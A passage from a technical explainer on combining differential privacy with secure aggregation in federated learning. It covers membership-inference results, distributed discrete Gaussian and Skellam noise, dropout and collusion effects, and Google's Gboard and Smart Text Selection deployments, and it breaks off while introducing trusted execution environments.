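A model can learn with a ratio somewhat above 1, because much of the noise falls in directions that hardly affect its answers, but a ratio of 128 is probably too high. Projects with millions of phones have a further advantage. Only a small random share of the phones takes part in each round, so an attacker cannot be sure that a given phone was included. A project with five companies usually lacks this advantage, because all five take part in every round.

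In *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning*, Kuehne-Schlinkert (2026) describes this problem in a project where five industrial sites trained a model to detect defective products. Client-level noise made training diverge, meaning the model got worse instead of settling. The main network was an extreme case, with 26 million parameters and 1,950 training records, for which the formula gives a ratio of over 600. A much smaller network trained on the same data showed no membership leak that needed hiding.

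Kuehne-Schlinkert used Texas-100, a public set of hospital discharge records in 100 classes, to measure how much noise degrades model performance on data that do leak. The experiment used ordinary central training on 10,000 records, with record-level noise and settings tuned for each epsilon.

| Privacy level | AUC of a loss-based attack | Accuracy on new records |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.79 | 53% |
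| Epsilon 8 | 0.55 | 42% |
| Epsilon 1 | 0.52 | 21% |

Most of the drop in AUC came with the first 11 points of lost accuracy. Going from epsilon 8 to epsilon 1 halved the accuracy and lowered the AUC by another 0.03. But a few patients could be exposed at epsilon 8 without the AUC showing it. At epsilon 1, the formula guarantees that no attack can identify more than 0.27% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a limit that this attack's score cannot reflect.

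Kuehne-Schlinkert's paper is mainly about a less demanding safeguard for such consortia, in which a trusted server checks each round whether clients have tampered with the model. The check catches careless tampering but does not protect against a client that only studies the models it receives. Kuehne-Schlinkert concludes that differential privacy is still the only tool that limits what such a client can learn.

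### Who pays for the noise

Average accuracy can hide large losses for some clients and some kinds of record. In *Feature Suppression and Differential Privacy for Residential Traffic Classification*, Lipcsey-Magyar and Pekar (2026) trained a model to sort the internet traffic of two homes into six categories. They used DP-SGD at epsilon 8 on about 1.6 million flows, each a record of a connection between two devices. The guarantee covered one flow, so it did not hide a household or even one device.

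The model's F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Averaged over categories, it fell from 0.67 to 0.62 in the larger home and from 0.52 to 0.39 in the smaller one. Classification of common traffic hardly got worse.

| Category in the smaller home | Share of its traffic | F1 without noise | F1 with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 54.4% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Network | 41.1% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
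| Social networks | 1.1% | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| System | 0.7% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Media | 0.5% | 0.16 | 0.02 |

A likely reason is that the noise is the same size whatever the model is learning, while a rare category has few records to outweigh it. Clipping may also contribute, but the experiment did not separate its effect from that of the noise. The pattern did not hold for the larger home's media traffic, which became easier to classify with noise. Each training round also took 3.4 times as long with noise.

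The noise brought no measurable gain in privacy. Two membership attacks on the finished models did little better than guessing even without it, with AUCs between 0.500 and 0.503 in both cases. The smaller of the two networks had only 646 parameters for over a million training records, so it had little room to memorise them. The attacks did not use the updates sent during training, which a curious server would see, so the main risk in federated learning remains untested. Lipcsey-Magyar and Pekar also used one epsilon and one clipping length without tuning them, and better settings might have reduced performance less.

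These results suggest that a small consortium should first measure whether the model leaks at all. If it does, a smaller model or fewer input measurements may reduce the leak with less loss of accuracy than adding noise, but neither guarantees protection against attacks that the consortium has not tried.

### Local noise against central noise

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro, 2020) was the first study to test differential privacy against the attacks of Nasr and colleagues, in which the attacker sees inside the model. It used the same four-participant setting, with values of epsilon at which the models remained useful. With local noise, each participant ran DP-SGD on its own records. With central noise, the server clipped whole updates and added noise to their average.

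The table gives their results on CIFAR-100. Each attack figure is the accuracy of a passive or an active attack, whichever was higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Defence | Unit of privacy | Model accuracy | Attack by the server | Attack by a participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Local noise, epsilon 8.6 | Record | 68% | 58% | 55% |
| Central noise, epsilon 5.8 | Client | 69% | Not tested | 58% |

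The server column is empty for central noise because that method assumes an honest server. The two epsilons are not comparable because they measure protection for different units. Clipping with too little noise for a useful guarantee lowered the success of the participant's attack only from 75% to 71%.

Later work gives reasons to be cautious about these figures. Naseri and colleagues reported only attack accuracy, which Carlini and colleagues later showed to be an unreliable measure. In the tests of CoFedMID, a defence in which clients cooperate, DP-SGD did poorly against one newer attack. The small loss of model accuracy from central noise is also surprising. By the formula above, client-level noise for four participants should greatly reduce model accuracy, and at Kuehne-Schlinkert's five sites it stopped the model from learning. One good result on image data is therefore weak evidence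 that a handful of hospitals could use this noise and still train an accurate model.

When clients add noise locally, they don't need to trust the server, but the total is noisier. If each of K clients adds enough noise to protect its own records, the total contains √K times as much noise as it would if the server had added the same amount once. This factor is 2 for four hospitals and about 32 for 1,000 phones. Combining distributed noise with secure aggregation avoids both the extra noise and the need to trust the server.

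## Noise divided among clients and hidden by secure aggregation

Clients that hide their updates with secure aggregation need to add much less noise than clients that rely on local noise alone, because only the sum still needs protection.

Suppose 100 clients each clip their update to a length of at most 1, and the sum needs noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every parameter. One client's participation then shifts the attacker's bell curve by at most one standard deviation. For a single round, this gives a μ of 1, or an epsilon of about 4.4 at a δ of 0.00001. The variances of independent noise add, so if each client adds noise with standard deviation s, the noise in the sum has standard deviation √100 · s, or 10s.

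| Method | Noise per client | Noise on the sum | Separation for someone who sees one update | Separation for someone who sees only the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full local noise | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Divided noise | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Central noise | 0 | 1 | No protection | 1 |

With full local noise, the sum is ten times as noisy as it needs to be. After the server divides by 100, the average update has noise of 0.1 in each parameter, compared with 0.01 when the clients divide the noise. With full local noise, a project would need 10,000 clients to reduce the noise in the average to 0.01.

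Noise divided among clients gives the same accuracy as central noise, but it protects clients only while their individual updates stay hidden. If an attacker saw a single update with noise of 0.1, the two bell curves to tell apart would be ten standard deviations from each other. That corresponds to an epsilon of about 92 for one round, and the attacker could identify practically every participant with almost no false positives. Secure aggregation prevents this by hiding the individual updates, but the sum it reveals still needs the clients' combined noise.

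### The distributed discrete Gaussian mechanism

Updates consist of decimal numbers, while secure aggregation adds whole numbers that wrap round at a limit. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, worked out how to convert one into the other and still prove a privacy guarantee. Their method has seven steps in each round:

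1. Each client clips its update to a maximum length.
2. It divides every entry by the size of a grid step, so that one step counts as 1.
3. It rotates the update by flipping the signs of some entries, in a random pattern that all clients share, and then mixing the entries with a fixed matrix. The length stays the same, but a single large entry spreads over all positions.
4. It rounds every entry at random to one of the two nearest whole numbers. For example, 38.7 becomes 39 with a probability of 70% and 38 with a probability of 30%, so rounding is correct on average.
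5. It adds noise from a discrete Gaussian distribution, a bell curve that takes only whole-number values.
6. It reduces every entry modulo a fixed number m and passes the result to the secure aggregation protocol, which gives the server only the sum modulo m.
7. The server reads the upper half of the range as negative numbers, then reverses the rotation and the scaling.

The table follows the three hospitals' updates through the client's steps. The clipping length is 0.5, the grid step 0.01 and the modulus 1,000. The target noise on the sum is 0.5, so each hospital adds 0.5/√3, or about 29 grid steps. For two parameters, the rotation turns (a, b) into ((a + b)/√2, (a − b)/√2), assuming the random pattern flips no signs. The hospitals are weighted equally because weighting them by number of records would complicate the guarantee.

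| Step | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update | (1.0, 0.1) | (0.3, −0.1) | (−0.1, 0.2) |
| Clipped | (0.50, 0.05) | (0.3, −0.1) | (−0.1, 0.2) |
| Scaled | (49.8, 5.0) | (30, −10) | (−10, 20) |
| Rotated | (38.7, 31.7) | (14.1, 28.3) | (7.1, −21.2) |
| Rounded | (39, 32) | (14, 28) | (7, −21) |
| Noise | (+21, −35) | (−40, +12) | (+8, −17) |
| Modulo 1,000 | (60, 997) | (974, 40) | (15, 962) |

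The server learns only the column totals modulo 1,000, which are (49, 999). It reads 999 as −1, multiplies by 0.01 to get (0.49, −0.01), and reverses the rotation to get (0.34, 0.35). The true sum of the clipped updates is (0.70, 0.15). The error is large because the three hospitals together add enough noise to hide one hospital's entire update, and the sum contains only three updates. With 100 clients, the same total noise would be added to a sum of 100 updates.

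Rounding also lengthened hospital A's scaled update slightly, from 50 steps to 50.4. The noise has to be large enough for the longest update a client can send, so a client rounds again if its rounded update is longer than a set limit.

### Why the noise has to be discrete

The masks in secure aggregation work because each is equally likely to be any number in a finite range. Ordinary Gaussian noise does not fit this finite arithmetic because it can take any real value. Computers also cannot represent it exactly, and the resulting numerical errors can break the privacy guarantee.

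Adding ordinary noise and then rounding does not solve the problem, because each client would round its own small share before anyone computed the total. The sum of the rounded shares no longer has the distribution that the proof assumes. Rounding would be harmless if it were applied to a total that already had enough noise, since later processing cannot make a private result less private.

Discrete Gaussian noise has a smaller defect of the same kind, because the sum of two discrete Gaussians is not exactly a discrete Gaussian. Kairouz and colleagues bound the difference, which shrinks extremely fast as the noise spreads over more grid steps. When both variances are 3, the probability of any outcome differs from its value under the exact discrete Gaussian by at most about one part in a trillion. The difference matters only when each client's share of the noise is smaller than about one grid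 step.

Some earlier work avoided this defect by having all clients generate the same noise from a shared secret, but Kairouz and colleagues point out that a single curious client can then subtract the noise.

### Wrap-around errors and 16-bit numbers

A modulus of 100 would let the server distinguish only the values from −49 to 50. Without noise, the hospitals' first entries add up to 60, which the server would read as −40. A wrap-around error is at least one whole modulus, here 100 steps or 1.0, which is twice the length of the longest update a hospital can send. Such errors harm only accuracy, because wrapping reveals nothing that the noisy sum does not.

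The range must therefore be wide enough for the sum. The rotation helps because it keeps any entry from being much larger than the rest. In a model with a million parameters, an update of length 1 that sits entirely in one entry becomes about 0.001 in every entry.

A wide range with few bits means a coarse grid, and rounding to a coarse grid can make an update much longer. Each entry changes by less than a step, but the changes add up across all the entries. By the formula in the proof, the squared length grows by up to about a quarter of a squared step for each parameter. The table applies this to 100 clients with updates of length 1 and a million parameters. It assumes a range of 8, which covers four standard deviations of the noisy sum on either side.

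| Bits per value | Grid step | Longest update after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.031 | 15.7 |
| 12 | 0.0020 | 1.40 |
| 14 | 0.00049 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 0.00012 | 1.002 |

For the same guarantee, the clients would need nearly 16 times as much noise at 8 bits, but only 0.2% more at 16 bits.

Kairouz and colleagues found the same pattern. They trained models to recognise handwritten characters from 3,400 writers, to predict the tags of posts on the programming forum Stack Overflow, and to predict the next word in those posts. The models had between one and five million parameters, 60 or 100 clients took part in each round, and the privacy guarantee was client-level. With fewer than 16 bits per value, compared with the usual 32 for uncompressed models, the method came close to the accuracy of ordinary central noise. At 12 bits, the tag predictor learned only at the largest epsilon they tried,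 15.

Accuracy also depended on the range. When the range covered only two standard deviations of the sum on either side, wrap-around errors made the estimates worse than with central noise, even with many bits. Ranges of three or four standard deviations closed this gap but gave worse estimates with few bits.

Noise that matches central noise also has the same trade-off between privacy and accuracy. In a larger next-word test with 1,000 clients per round and 18 bits, noise of 0.5 times the clipping length gave an epsilon of about 10, and noise of 0.3 times gave about 234. The setting meant to preserve accuracy reached about 25.2% accuracy with noise of only 0.07 times the clipping length, so its epsilon must be higher still.

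### The reported epsilon does not cover the server

Published epsilons for this method usually account for the extra protection that comes from picking clients at random in each round. Kairouz and colleagues note that this protection holds against an analyst who receives the models but not against the server, which contacts the clients and so knows who took part.

The server's advantage over an analyst can be large. In the handwriting test, the server picked 100 of 3,400 writers in each of 1,500 rounds, so it chose the average writer about 44 times. Suppose every round had the noise of the 100-client example, with a separation of 1. The server would know which 44 rounds to examine, so its separation would grow to √44, or about 6.6. An analyst would have to consider all the rounds, and the standard approximation for random sampling gives a separation of about 1.5. At a false positive rate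 of 0.1%, the analyst's strongest possible attack would find about 5% of participants, while the server's would find practically all of them.

These limits assume an attacker who already knows the client's updates, and a real server would be less successful. Even so, a project that divides noise among clients because it does not trust the server should also report an epsilon calculated without the benefit of sampling.

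### What the Skellam mechanism fixes

The discrete Gaussian mechanism has two practical weaknesses. The sum of the clients' noise shares does not exactly follow a discrete Gaussian distribution, and standard machine-learning software lacks a function for drawing the noise. Engineers may write their own, and a careless implementation can break the privacy guarantee.

*The Skellam Mechanism for Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Agarwal, Kairouz and Liu, 2021) replaces the discrete Gaussian with the Skellam distribution, which describes the difference between two independent Poisson counts. A Poisson count is the number of random events in a fixed period, and most statistical software can generate one. The sum of independent Skellam variables is also a Skellam variable, so if the total needs a variance of V, each of n clients adds noise with a variance of V/n, and the total has exactly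 the intended distribution.

The rest of the method stays the same, including clipping, rotation, random rounding and the modular sum. Skellam noise gives a slightly weaker guarantee than Gaussian noise with the same variance, but the difference shrinks as the variance grows. In the 100-client example with a grid step of 0.01, the difference is less than a thousandth of the Gaussian privacy loss.

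An older alternative, binomial noise, has a more serious flaw. With some small probability it produces an output that reveals for certain whether a client took part.

Models trained on handwriting, Shakespeare's plays and Stack Overflow posts were as accurate with Skellam noise as with Gaussian or discrete Gaussian noise. Skellam noise also matched the accuracy of Gaussian noise when 10,000 simulated clients estimated an average, given enough bits. Its advantage over the discrete Gaussian appears mainly when many clients each add very little noise and have few bits to send their updates. When values are rounded to a fine grid, the two give almost the same privacy and accuracy, although Skellam noise is still easier to implement.

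### Dropouts and colluding clients

Secure aggregation can repair the masks of a client that loses its connection, but it cannot restore the noise which that client never sent. In the 100-client example, if 20 clients drop out, the other 80 supply a variance of 0.8 instead of 1. Colluding clients have the same effect because they can tell the server what noise they added, and the server can subtract it. The guarantee that Kairouz and colleagues prove therefore counts only trustworthy clients. If n of these take part, each adding noise of size σ, and the clipping length is c, the separation is about

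c / (√n · σ)

If 20 clients drop out and 30 others collude, the noise from 50 clients is missing. The table shows the effect in a single round.

| Clients whose noise is missing | Noise left on the sum | Separation | Epsilon at δ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 1.12 | 5.0 |
| 30 | 0.84 | 1.20 | 5.4 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 6.6 |
| 90 | 0.32 | 3.16 | 17.9 |
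| 99 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 92 |

Guarantees weaken gradually at first, as Kairouz and colleagues also found when they calculated the effect of dropouts. They become much weaker only when most of the noise is missing. In the last row, a client is protected only by its own share of 0.1. An untrustworthy server could cause this by filling a round with fake clients that add no noise.

Each colluding client removes a larger share of the noise when the group is small. If five companies divide the noise and two of them collude with the server, the separation rises by 29%. If four collude, it more than doubles.

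When clients drop out, the server can count how many are missing and add their share of the noise to the sum before releasing the model. This preserves protection against outsiders but not against the server, which has already seen the sum with too little noise.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of systems that combine cryptography with differential privacy, approaches the same requirement from the clients' side. When some clients drop out, the rest must still supply enough noise for the central guarantee. The simplest way is for every client to add more than its share. To tolerate 20 missing clients out of 100, each adds 1/√80, or about 0.112, instead of 0.1. If nobody is missing, the sum then has noise of 1.12 instead of 1. The noise grows by the same factor as in the separation column, so tolerating 50 missing clients requires 41% more noise, and tolerating 99 requires every client to add full local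 noise.

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* suggests sizing each client's noise so that the total is enough even if only the minimum number of clients needed to complete secure aggregation remain. In the protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, that minimum is more than half the clients, so allowing for dropouts alone would raise the standard deviation of the total noise by at most about 41%. Allowing for colluding clients would require more noise.

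*Dordis* (2022) describes a way to get some of this accuracy back. Every client first adds more noise than it should need, and the server removes the excess once it knows who dropped out. In the example with room for 20 dropouts, it could work as follows:

1. Each client adds noise with a variance of 1/80, or 0.0125, made up of many small independent pieces.
2. Ten clients drop out. The 90 that remain need a variance of only 1/90 each, or 0.0111.
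3. Each remaining client sends the server the pieces that make up the difference of 0.0014, and the server subtracts them from the sum.
4. The sum keeps a variance of 90 × 1/90, which is exactly 1.

Revealing the extra pieces is safe because they are independent of the noise that stays. If a client disconnects before sending them, the sum merely keeps too much noise. But the clients have to learn the true number of dropouts, because a server that claimed too few could get them to reveal noise they still need. The scheme also does nothing about collusion. Unlike dropouts, clients that secretly pass on their noise can't be counted, so a project must keep the spare noise for them in every round.

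### Threshold encryption and a chosen level of trust

In *A Hybrid Approach to Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, Truex and colleagues (2018) had already combined divided noise with cryptography to protect both the messages and the finished model.

Their system uses threshold encryption, in which a minimum number of parties, always more than one, must cooperate to decrypt a message. Each party adds its share of the noise to its update and encrypts the result. The server adds the encrypted updates without reading them, and the parties then help to decrypt only the sum.

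The system's setting t is the minimum number of honest parties that do not collude. *Privacy Preserving Federated Learning in Medical Imaging with Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) explains that t determines both how much noise each honest party must add and how many parties must cooperate to decrypt. A lower t requires more noise from each honest party, to make up for the noise that colluders can subtract. With 100 clients and a t of 60, up to 40 might collude, so decryption must require at least 41.

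In the 100-client example, each client would add noise of about 1/√t, where t is the number of participants the project is willing to trust. Each client's noise is 0.1 at t = 100, the smallest possible share, 0.14 at t = 50, and 1 at t = 1, which is full local noise. A project can therefore choose any point between central and local noise by setting t.

Truex and colleagues tested the system on three kinds of model and reported that it outperformed existing methods. Because the noise grows more slowly with the number of parties than in earlier methods, more parties can take part with less loss of accuracy. But the system predates the work on discrete noise, and Kairouz and colleagues list it among earlier designs that ignored rounding and wrap-around, so its guarantee assumes more exact arithmetic than a real system has.

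Threshold encryption is also slow. *HybridAlpha* (2019), which identifies the encryption in Truex and colleagues' system as threshold Paillier encryption, replaces it with a method that relies on an outside authority. This greatly reduces training time, but participants have to trust that authority too.

### Full noise or fractional noise: DDP-SA and SaFer-FL

Some newer designs combine noise and cryptography without reducing the noise. In *DDP-SA* (Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine, 2026), each client clips the gradient of every record, adds up the clipped gradients and adds Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a bell curve. The client adds as much noise as it would need if the server saw its update. It then splits the result into parts for several intermediate servers, as in the oilfield design *PVBRF-ID*, and these servers cannot read the result unless they all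 pool their parts. Each intermediate server adds up the parts it receives, and a main server combines the totals.

The cryptography in DDP-SA therefore hides updates that already have noise. Wei and colleagues prove that the combined system has the same epsilon as local noise alone. This bound is correct but cautious, because it does not account for the sum containing every client's noise. With six clients, the noise in the sum is √6, or about 2.4, times as large as one client's noise. Someone who sees only the sum therefore learns less than the epsilon allows, but the extra noise lowers the model's accuracy. If the clients divided the noise instead, the sum would need 2.4 times less noise to meet the stated epsilon, as long as the clients were honest and the servers did not all collude.

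In a small experiment, clients trained a three-parameter model on 10,000 made-up records to learn the rule y = x₁ + x₂ + 1. The model trained with DDP-SA explained 96.7% of the variation in the test data, compared with 93.6% for the one trained with local noise at the same settings. The cryptography cannot have caused this difference, because the servers recover exactly the sum that local noise would have produced. Random variation between runs or some difference between the two implementations is a likelier explanation, though Wei and colleagues take the result as an advantage of their design.

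The reported epsilon of 0.1 is also for one round, and training took 2,436 rounds. The total epsilon is about 47 under the formula Wei and colleagues give for many rounds. The noise is sized to one record's gradient, so even this guarantee covers a single record, not a client's whole dataset. The cryptography added little time, raising the average round from 8.4 to 10 seconds, but each client uploaded three times as much data because there were three intermediate servers.

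*Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, by El Bacha, Akram and colleagues, presents SaFer-FL, which uses cryptography to reduce the noise. The method is mainly meant to make a model's errors more similar for men and women. The server uses secure aggregation to get the total number of records of each kind that the clients hold. Clients then give more weight to under-represented groups during training and add noise before the server combines their models.

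The noise comes from the discrete Laplace distribution. A draw from it has the same distribution as the sum of n independent shares, for any n, where each share is the difference between two draws from a negative binomial distribution. Suppose 75 clients want an epsilon of 1 and one client can change the sum by at most 100 grid steps. If each client adds one share, the noise on the sum has a standard deviation of about 141 steps, compared with about 1,225 if each client added a full draw.

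A single client's noise share gives even less protection here than in the Gaussian case. With these numbers, the share is exactly zero about 88% of the time, so someone who saw the client's value before encryption would usually see it without noise.

El Bacha and colleagues trained simple classifiers on film ratings from 75 users and on criminal-justice records divided among 20 simulated clients.

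| Setting | Accuracy on film ratings | Accuracy on criminal-justice records |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated learning | 62.4% | 70.8% |
| SaFer-FL without noise | 62.0% | 70.4% |
| SaFer-FL, epsilon 10 | 61.2% | 69.4% |
| SaFer-FL, epsilon 5 | 59.8% | 68.8% |
| SaFer-FL, epsilon 1 | 58.8% | 68.0% |

These losses are more serious than they look. About 58% of the film ratings were positive, so a model that always predicted a positive rating would do nearly as well as SaFer-FL at epsilon 1. Fairness improved on both datasets. On the film data, the average gap between men's and women's error rates was 0.141 with ordinary federated learning, 0.014 with SaFer-FL without noise, and 0.042 with SaFer-FL at epsilon 1.

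The privacy guarantee has several gaps. The design assumes that all clients are honest and that a trusted dealer hands out the keys. The tests had no dropouts, but if 15 of the 75 clients disappeared, the sum would have only 80% of the intended noise variance. The training procedure has no clipping step, and without a limit on each client's influence, the noise cannot be sized correctly. The server also receives the totals for each group without noise, so the stated epsilon does not cover them. El Bacha and colleagues do not explain how they spread the epsilon over 300 rounds of training. If it applies to each round separately, an epsilon of 1 becomes 300 by simple addition.

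| Design | Noise each client adds | Does the cryptography reduce the noise? | Whom clients must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete Gaussian and Skellam | A share | Yes, to about the level of central noise | Enough other clients to add their noise and not collude |
| Truex and colleagues | A share that depends on t | Yes, by more as t rises | At least t parties |
| DDP-SA | The full amount | No, it hides updates that already have noise | At least one intermediate server; no one for the stated epsilon |
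| SaFer-FL | A share | Yes | All other clients and the key dealer |

Both newer designs are also less suited to large neural networks, because their Laplace noise depends on the sum of the absolute changes in all parameters, while Gaussian noise depends on the length of the update. In a model with a million parameters, an update of length 1 can have absolute changes that add up to 1,000. The Laplace noise would then have to be up to about 1,000 times larger in every parameter for a similar guarantee in one round. The tests used small models, so they don't show this problem. Neither team ran a membership inference attack, so the only evidence that their designs prevent one is the formal guarantees.

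## Google's phone keyboard models

Most tests of these combinations have used public datasets and simulated clients, but Google has also used the combinations to train models on data from millions of real phones. Many of these are small language models for Gboard, Google's keyboard app, which uses them to suggest the next word and to choose between possible readings of what someone typed. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes more than twenty Gboard models, each with between 2.4 and 6.4 million parameters and a client-level differential privacy guarantee.

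### Noise that cancels in later rounds

Google cannot choose phones at random, because a phone trains only while it is charging and on an unmetered network. The usual calculations of epsilon assume random selection, so they do not apply. Xu and colleagues used DP-FTRL, a method that does not rely on random selection and needs less noise because it correlates the noise across rounds.

Each released model is the starting model plus the running total of updates. If the server adds fresh noise in every round, the noise in the total after 2,048 rounds is √2,048, or about 45, times as large as after one. DP-FTRL instead groups the rounds into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The server draws noise once for each block and builds each running total from as few blocks as possible.

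| After round | Blocks in the running total | Draws of noise in the total | Draws with fresh noise every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1–2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1–2 and 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1–4 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 1–4, 5–6 and 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 8 | 1–8 | 1 | 8 |

Between rounds 3 and 4, the server removes the noise for block 1–2 and block 3 and adds the noise for block 1–4, so later rounds cancel some of the noise from earlier ones.

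However, each update now counts in several blocks, so each block needs more noise for the same protection. With eight rounds, an update from round 1 affects four blocks, so every block needs √4, or 2, times as much noise, which uses up most of the gain. With 2,048 rounds, an update affects 12 blocks and each block needs about 3.5 times as much noise, but no total contains more than 11 blocks. The noise in the total is then at most about 11.5 times that of a single fresh draw, compared with 45 times.

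This calculation assumes that each phone takes part once. If a phone returns soon afterwards, its two updates add up in many of the same blocks, so those blocks need more noise. Gboard therefore made phones wait between two and six days before taking part again.

Each round had at least 6,500 phones and noise of 7 times the clipping length. Xu and colleagues found that models trained with 500 phones and noise of 0.54 times that length reached similar accuracy. The noise per phone is the same, so the larger rounds hide each phone's update behind 13 times as much noise with almost no loss of accuracy, as long as there are enough phones. Portugal had only about 830,000 eligible phones, so 6,500 a round would use them all within 128 rounds.

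### What the guarantees allow

Google reports the guarantee as ρ (rho), the measure used in zero-concentrated differential privacy. Smaller values mean stronger privacy. With Gaussian noise, ρ equals μ²/2, where μ is the separation between the attacker's two bell curves. The last column of the table converts ρ into the largest share of participating phones that any attack on the released models could identify at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

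| Next-word model | Rounds | Most times one phone took part | ρ | Most phones an attacker can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 530 | 8 | 1.86 | 12% |
| English (US) | 2,800 | 7 | 1.31 | 7% |
| English (US), with secure aggregation | 1,360 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.9% |
| Spanish (Spain) | 1,900 | 3 | 0.35 | 1.2% |
| Spanish (Spain), with secure aggregation | 1,750 | 4 | 0.52 | 1.9% |

Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) reports that more than 30 Gboard models had client-level guarantees by early 2024, with epsilons from 0.994 to 13.69 at a δ of 10⁻¹⁰. The highest epsilon, 13.69, corresponds to a ρ of 1.86, the value for the Portuguese model.

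Xu and colleagues did not count the privacy loss from a modest amount of tuning in these figures. The figures also cover only one device, so someone who types on a phone and a tablet has less protection.

Google combined this noise with secure aggregation for only two models, US English and Spanish in Spain. The US English model had a much better privacy guarantee than the version without secure aggregation, but this was because it trained for fewer rounds and phones had to wait six days instead of two. The Spanish model's guarantee was weaker with secure aggregation. In both languages, accuracy was about the same with secure aggregation as without it, but training was notably slower.

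### What the server still sees

In all these models, the server adds the noise, so the guarantee covers the released models but not what Google's server receives. Even with secure aggregation, the server receives the exact sum of at least 6,500 updates. The bound that Ngo and colleagues proved puts two worst-case updates from one phone at least 38 standard deviations apart for a model with 2.4 million parameters.

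The method also assumes that the server really adds the noise. Phone owners could inspect the code on their own devices with a lot of effort, but they could not check what ran on the server.

### Divided noise for text selection

Google tried to remove this assumption with Smart Text Selection, an Android feature that predicts how much text a user wants to select. The system uses the discrete Gaussian and Skellam mechanisms to divide the noise among the phones (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023, *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning*). The same protection covers the performance figures that phones report during training. With 12 bits per parameter, the method was as accurate as adding the noise centrally.

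The guarantee was weak, however, with an epsilon in the hundreds, because the team chose an amount of noise that would preserve the model's quality. To find out whether so little noise helped, Hartmann and Kairouz's team used a memorisation test called Secret Sharer. Testers plant made-up phrases, called canaries, in the training data and check how highly the trained model ranks them among similar phrases it never saw. A memorised canary ranks near the top.

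The noise more than doubled the rank of the relevant canaries, so a canary in 50th place would drop below 100th. The comparison models also used secure aggregation, so the improvement came from the noise. This is good evidence that the models memorised less, but it does not show how many real users an attacker could identify at a low false positive rate. Hartmann and Kairouz warn that a malicious server could still bypass the guarantee.

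*Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), a review by Google researchers, explains why the epsilon was so large. The phones drew fresh noise every round, and Google could not use random selection to strengthen the guarantee. Correlated noise would have given a better trade-off, but it is hard to divide among phones.

### Passing noise from one group of clients to the next

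With correlated noise, the noise from earlier rounds has to be stored so that it can be cancelled later. If the server stores it, the server can subtract it and recover the exact sum. If the phones store it, those that added noise in round 3 may be offline in round 4, and a different group has to cancel noise that it does not have.

Bienstock, Kumar and Polychroniadou (2024), in *DMM*, solve this with a distributed matrix mechanism. It is named for the general form of correlated noise, in which a matrix sets how much of each earlier draw goes into each round's noise. Clients keep the noise secret-shared and pass it to the next group without anyone learning it.

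Suppose three clients jointly store a noise value of 7. They use the line 7 + 3x, and clients 1, 2 and 3 hold its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two clients can work out the line's value at x = 0, for example as 2 × 10 − 13 = 7, but one client alone cannot. To pass the 7 on, clients 1 and 2 each split their own value in the same way, using the lines 10 + 2x and 13 − 4x, so the third client can go offline.

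| | New client 1 | New client 2 | New client 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece of old client 1's value, 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Piece of old client 2's value, 13 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| New value: 2 × first piece − second piece | 15 | 23 | 31 |

The new values lie on the line 7 + 8x, so any two of the new clients could recover 7, although none of them has seen it. The real protocol uses whole numbers that wrap round, so a single value reveals nothing about the secret.

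Shares can also be added and subtracted without recovering the numbers behind them, which makes correlated noise possible:

1. Each client clips and rounds its update, draws a share of new noise, and splits both into pieces for the other clients in its group.
2. The clients add up the pieces they receive, which gives them shares of the group's total update and total new noise.
3. They combine these with their shares of the old noise, using the weights in the matrix, and send the results to the server. The server can reconstruct only the total update with correlated noise.
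4. They pass their shares of the noise to the next round's group.

Handing over one number at a time would be far too inefficient, so Bienstock and colleagues pack many numbers into each share. The table shows how much data each client must transfer per round for a next-word model with 64 clients per round.

| Form of correlated noise | Simple hand-over | Packed hand-over | Ordinary secure aggregation |
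|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks of rounds, as in DP-FTRL | 11.4 GB | 25.1 MB | 16.2 MB |
| Best possible correlation | 2.13 TB | 4.68 GB | 16.2 MB |

The more efficient form was slightly less accurate than the best one. In training runs with 40 clients per round, the method was 5 to 6 percentage points more accurate than the distributed discrete Gaussian at predicting the next word, and about 4 points more accurate at recognising handwriting. Its next-word accuracy was close to that of the best method with central noise. The comparison gives the distributed discrete Gaussian an advantage, because its epsilon, unlike the new method's, relies on random selection of clients.

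The protocol tolerates clients that drop out or cheat as long as they make up less than half of each group. Cheating clients can distort the total but cannot learn more about the others. For phones, the main difficulty is likely to be timing, because each group has to send its shares to the next before going offline, and Gboard's rounds had about a hundred times as many clients as these tests.

### Trusted hardware that outsiders can check

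Google has instead moved the work onto its own servers, inside trusted execution environments. These are protected areas of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. The processor can also issue a signed report identifying the program running inside. Google uses versions made by AMD and Intel.

The plan appeared in Eichner, Ramage and colleagues' *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024). In the version that Google now uses, a phone's data passes through these steps:

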